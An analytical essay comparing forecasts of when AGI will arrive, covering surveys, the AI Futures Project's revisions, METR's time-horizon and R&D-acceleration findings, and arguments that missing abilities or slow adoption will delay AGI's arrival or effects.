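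The answers to these two differently worded questions are 69 years apart and hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made practical difficulties easier to imagine.

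Both dates had also changed a lot in a year. The dates in the previous survey, from 2022, were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

The survey asked some researchers how likely the milestone was within a given number of years, and others how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Researchers asked for a number of years tended to give earlier dates than those asked for a probability, though someone with a consistent view would give matching answers to both questions.

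In an early wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The institute's first report mistakenly presented these percentages as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A forecaster who was certain that 70% of the panel would choose moderate progress and 30% rapid progress would answer 30% for rapid progress, despite seeing no chance that most panellists would choose it. After readers pointed out the error, the institute revised the report and the post that announced it, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question doesn't have this problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

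### A survey about methods, not dates

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The article is about later dates for AGI, but the survey question was about methods.

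A researcher who expected someone to invent a better learning algorithm in 2027 could have answered "very unlikely", and so could one who expected no such invention this century. A third researcher who thought that scaling would work, but only after forty more years of building data centres, would have answered "likely" while expecting AGI later than the first researcher did.

The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. If a company achieved AGI in 2028 with a model that continually updated its own weights, the 76% would have been right about the method, but AGI would still have come early. The survey is good evidence that in early 2025 most of these researchers thought AGI needed new ideas. To infer a date from that, we would also need to know how soon they expected someone to find those ideas.

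### Forecasts that moved in both directions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and revise them at any time. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners, do well on exams in many subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The typical forecast was about fifty years away in 2020 and about five years away in early 2025. By the end of 2025 it had moved later, to around 2033. The model car requirement makes this definition stricter than LEAP's in one respect, since a system could do every office job without being able to control a robot's hands.

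The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has also moved its forecasts both earlier and later. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

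The dates then moved earlier again. The table shows the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

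| Milestone | Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Before November 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes most of April's change to faster progress in coding. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. The forecasters had estimated that this task length was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

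In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the speed-up, the simplest version assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially:

months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(u needed − 1) / (u now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The formula then gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The inputs are uncertain, and a doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo's lowest plausible value for the current speed-up was roughly 1.04, a figure from a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit. With that figure and the 5-month doubling time, the date would be spring 2030.

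Two other methods, one based on METR's task lengths and one on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. Since the same people chose the inputs for all three, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. Another member of the group, Brendan Halstead, thought the combined model was too confident. He gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

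### The revision of November 2026

In November METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Zvi Mowshowitz. METR estimated that the company's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

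Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was therefore progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

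They checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending AI company employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times and kept only the runs in which the current effect is 1.7. The median date in those runs is February 2027, the earliest of these estimates, but it moves later if the runs must also match a smaller effect of 1.2 in May 2026.

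Most of these calculations depend on a short and uncertain record. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary, but they think errors are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

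Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028, assuming no one tries to slow AI down.

These forecasts change so quickly that old ones are misleading. In October 2026 Voss reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. That revision dated from January, and the group had since moved its dates earlier, first in April and again in August. A month after the article, Kokotajlo expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

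The size of the January change is also doubtful. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that *AI 2027* described the most likely course of events, not a median. The two can differ by years, because a forecast may peak early but still put much of its probability on later decades. When the group published the scenario, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, one of its main milestones, was 2030.

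### Why 2027 and 2050 are so far apart

The AI Futures Project gives a much earlier date than LEAP for a target that requires more ability, so their different definitions do not explain the gap. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while LEAP's system only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks.

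LEAP's other requirements could explain some of the delay. The system must be for sale under a price cap, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. A company might use an AI researcher internally for months before selling it. But these requirements would more plausibly add a few years than two decades.

The two forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. LEAP's question has no such condition, so a panellist who expected governments to halt AI development for ten years should have given a later date. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's technical forecast and still expect AGI much later.

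Forecasts also depend on who is asked. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, whereas the AI Futures Project consists of a few people who study this question full time. Its members know the evidence in much more detail, but they share a model and influence one another's estimates. People who choose to work on imminent AGI are also more likely than others to expect AGI soon.

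Forecasters probably disagree most about whether AI will speed up its own development. Research that would take ten years at the current pace would take less than four if the pace doubled after each fifth of the work, because the five stages would take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years. The AI Futures Project's models include this kind of feedback, and METR's report persuaded the project's members that the feedback had already begun.

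LEAP's panellists answered six months before that report, but timing explains only part of the gap. In April, before the survey wave opened, Kokotajlo already expected automated coders in 2028 and Lifland expected them in 2030.

### How recent forecasts have held up

Most forecasters have underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, compared predictions from 2024 and 2025 with the results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that developments they expected in six months have usually taken six to eighteen months.

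The eighth wave of LEAP shows the same pattern. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, when, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes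 problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

These misses suggest that researchers' dates for AGI may also be too late, though not necessarily by as much, because much office work, unlike mathematics and coding, has no answer that a computer can check. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026. So a forecaster could have been badly wrong about benchmarks but right about the economy, and LEAP's definition depends on both ability and usefulness at work.

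LEAP's panel had begun to raise its expectations of AI's impact before most of these results. In the eighth wave, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Answers were on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The question was not about AGI, so the answers do not directly measure how far the panel's expected date for AGI had moved.

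AI may also be progressing more slowly at real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Naam argues that test makers favour tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, whereas real research is messier. He used little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic had not released comparable figures.

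## The argument from missing abilities to a decade or more

Surveys record dates but seldom the reasoning behind them. Researchers who explain why they expect AGI to take a decade or more usually point to something that current systems can't do. Their argument has four premises:

1. Current AI systems lack a certain ability, such as continual learning.
2. AGI requires that ability.
3. Present methods will not produce it, however far companies scale them up.
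4. Researchers will need many years to find methods that do.

If all four premises are true, AGI is many years away. But only the last one is about time, so someone could accept the other three and still expect a researcher to find the missing method within a year.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and listed continual learning among the things AI agents lacked. Khoja and Hiscott replied within days. They agreed that continual learning was missing, that AGI needed it and that it would take a breakthrough. Yet Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 on the ten-ability profile by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, which he thought would take a few years.

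### Who holds which premise

According to *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), Karpathy based his estimate of a decade on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out right or wrong, not on a calculation. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and said that "it just feels like a decade to me". His standard for an agent was an employee or intern you would hire to work with you (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the agents of the time were "cognitively lacking" and that fixing this would take about ten years (reported in Coacci, 2025).

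Karpathy changed his mind about agents within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving 80% of it to agents in December. In February 2026 he still thought that agents needed people for direction, judgement and ideas. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October he was saying advanced AI could finish in weeks what might once have taken very experienced professionals years. These statements don't give a new date for AGI, but they do show that getting agents to write software, the problem he knew best, took much less than a decade.

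Before leaving Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Language models predict the next word and video generators predict pixels, whereas JEPA compresses what it observes into a more abstract description, discards the unimportant details and predicts at that level. A robot using Meta's version learned to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to build models that predict the results of actions, which is close to what a causal model does. His argument is about which method will work, and it would be compatible with AGI in five years if his own method succeeded.

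Ilya Sutskever also thinks AI needs new ideas, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field has returned to an age of research, with much bigger computers. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A decade is near the middle of that range, but the range starts in 2030.

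The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on cases unlike those in their training data. He thinks different parts of the mind work in different ways, so he favours hybrid systems over one large network. In an October 2025 lecture, summarised by R&D World, he said that scaling laws, the observed tendency of larger models to perform better, were only regularities like Moore's law and could stop in the same way. He cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025, as examples of scaling running out. Models have improved a great deal since then, and according to the publication Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

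Patel bases his case on learning on the job. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz includes him among those who moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic.

Nathan Lambert already counts current systems as AGI, so his doubts concern superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. He writes that this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, and if AGI needs a fundamentally different kind of model, faster engineering is unlikely to be enough to reach it.

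### How long three breakthroughs might take

A simple calculation shows how several missing abilities could add up to a decade. Suppose AGI needs three breakthroughs, one each for causal reasoning, continual learning and generalisation. Suppose also that each has the same chance of arriving in any given month, if it has not arrived already, and that the average wait is 8 years. The chance that a particular breakthrough has arrived within t years is then

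1 − e^(−t/8)

This probability reaches 50% after 8 × ln 2 ≈ 5.5 years. The median is shorter than the average because a few very long waits pull the average up.

If the three breakthroughs are independent, the chance that all of them have arrived is

(1 − e^(−t/8))³

The probability that all the problems have been solved is one in eight after 5.5 years and reaches 50% after 12.6 years. So a researcher could consistently think that each problem on the list will probably be solved within six years and expect AGI to take more than a decade.

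| What AGI still needs | Median wait | If research goes three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, or three that arrive together | 5.5 years | 1.8 years |
| Two independent breakthroughs | 9.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Three independent breakthroughs | 12.6 years | 4.2 years |
| Three breakthroughs, each building on the one before | 21.4 years | 7.1 years |

The 8-year average is invented, and a different figure would change every number in proportion. But the table shows that the forecast depends as much on how the problems are related and how fast research goes as on which abilities are missing.

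In this model, the time a problem has already been open makes no difference to the time remaining. In reality, a long record of failure is some evidence that a problem is hard, but counting years exaggerates that evidence when a field is growing. If research effort doubles every two years, half of all the work ever done on a problem took place in the last two. Growth like this weakens the argument people sometimes make that a problem such as catastrophic forgetting is unlikely to be solved soon because it has been open since the 1980s.

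### Whether they are three separate problems

The 12.6-year figure assumes that solving one problem does not help solve the others. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that this is wrong for causal reasoning and generalisation, because coping with a wide range of changes requires the same information as having an approximate causal model. Under the theorem's conditions, a training method that achieved one would also achieve most of what the other requires.

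Continual learning overlaps with causal inference and generalisable reasoning. An agent that can work out an unfamiliar situation from its context window has less need to change its weights, as the agents in ForkWorld showed. Poor causal reasoning can also limit what an agent learns from practice, as it seemed to in Continual Learning Bench. GPT-6 Astra needed some of each ability for its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, because it had to find out what its actions did, infer the rules of an unfamiliar game and carry them into later levels.

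But progress has been uneven. Astra met ACED's standard in only 43% of the simulated systems, although ACED also requires an agent to experiment on something unfamiliar. Despite Astra's success at games that last a few hundred moves, researchers still have no way to turn months of work into lasting skill. If all three abilities were one problem, these results should have improved together. The abilities are probably related but not identical, which in the illustration would put the median between 5.5 and 12.6 years. Treating generalisation as largely solved and the other two as independent would give a median of 9.8 years.

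### Obstacles that fell quickly

Since 2024, predictions that a task would stay out of AI's reach have often proved wrong within a year or two. The ARC-AGI-3 games remained unsolved for about six months. Researchers' median forecast in late 2024 for when a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty would be solved was about 28 years too late.

This record is stronger evidence against a wait of a decade or more than against the need for new methods. The first reasoning models were a new idea in 2024, and they overcame several obstacles that larger models alone had not. A sceptic who said in 2023 that language models needed a breakthrough to reason well would have been right, but it came about a year later.

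Some forecasts have also been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July after more data came in. At the original 65%, the rapid advance to superintelligence that they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A forecast that is too fast by this much can still be far more accurate than one that put such an advance decades away.

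### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are one attempt to put a number on this progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human expert would need, k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds at 80% of tasks that would take an expert 6.75 hours. The model may finish much faster, since the horizon measures difficulty by the time a human would need.

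The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028. Even if each doubling took twice as long, it would get there in 2030.

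Long horizons are hard to measure, though. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this much too low, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. But the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November METR reported 27 hours, only slightly above her original forecast. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so it is not clear that she had underestimated progress.

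A more serious objection is that a computer can mark most of the tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models may be improving fastest where METR can best measure them. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its finding that capabilities accelerated when reasoning models arrived.

METR included some tasks that call for judgement in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these weaknesses may be temporary.

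Records of real work show similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Writing code should suit the agents because it can be checked, so checkability alone does not explain the difference.

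John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in September about a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to seem stupid after about a month of use. Even if a model writes far more code than a person, it does not make a researcher a hundred times as productive, because whatever it does badly soon limits the work. He thought there might be more of these cycles than people expect.

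### Whether AI can find the missing ideas

The claim that breakthroughs will take many years is easiest to defend if people have to make them without help from AI. After an investigation at Anthropic, METR attributed most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI had made research 1.7 times as fast. In the waiting-time illustration, that speed-up would cut the wait from 12.6 years to 7.4.

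Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it is hard to tell by how much.

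*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from its ability to program them. The model receives one of eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. It describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the results to plan the next one. The model has 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

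The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. This means it needed roughly 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40. A typical attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after years of doubling every 14 months.

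Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, brought his forecast forward partly because of this result. In May he had thought an AI able to train its own successor would most likely appear by the end of 2028, with a 30% chance in 2027. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that he now considers 2027 the most likely year.

The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of how long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models have become much quicker at matching a good researcher's result, but their ability to surpass it has improved more slowly. They also accounted for chance less carefully than the strongest experts, who first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more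 likely to mistake luck for the effect of a change.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to give quick, clear feedback. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Efficiency fell by a similar proportion in both models they tested this way, which suggests that unclear goals lower performance without necessarily slowing its growth.

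Of 540 solutions the models submitted, most tuned a known method or combined several, a few modified one, and none contained a component new to the research literature. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either. This fits Lambert's view that faster engineering need not produce a different kind of model. But the human experts also invented nothing. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, in which case we can't tell from this test whether models are worse at inventing than people.

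Choosing the problem is a separate skill, which TasteVal does not test. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher.

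If AI speeds up experiments but not the search for ideas, it shortens the wait by less than the headline figures suggest. Suppose researchers spend half the time before a breakthrough building and running experiments, and half finding the right idea. Making the experiments three times as fast would then cut 12.6 years to 8.4, and making them instantaneous would cut it only to 6.3. This division may be too simple, because researchers often get ideas from experiments, and faster experiments let them try ideas they would otherwise have dismissed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some indication of how quickly AI is speeding up experimental work. People who used Fable 5 to make a training program run faster needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. That was a small pilot on a single, purely engineering task.

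### Slow change without a missing ability

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to change society gradually, but they do not base this on a list of things AI can't do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

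The argument for a decade or more could hold even if all three abilities arrived next year. Suppose a hospital wants to change how it schedules operations. The analysis and software take 8 months, and agreeing new contracts, satisfying regulators and training staff take another 16. Even if an AI did the analysis and software in an afternoon, the project would still take 16 months. The usual precedent is electricity. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

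This forecast is about AI's effects, not about when AGI will exist. Under a definition based on abilities, AGI could arrive in 2028 and still take twenty years to change most workplaces. LEAP's definition falls between one based on abilities and one based on effects, because it requires a system to be on sale and affordable but doesn't require it to be widely used.

The argument applies least to AI companies. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If AI research is what speeds up AI, the organisations that most affect when AGI arrives are also adopting AI fastest, and slow adoption in hospitals would not hold them back.

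Better abilities would also remove some of the delay elsewhere. Firms have to reorganise around current AI partly because it can't pick up their way of working as a new employee would, which was Patel's complaint. A system that learned on the job could fit into the hospital's existing procedures, so the hospital wouldn't have to change them first. The regulator would still have to approve it, and someone would still have to decide who was responsible if it wrongly postponed an operation.
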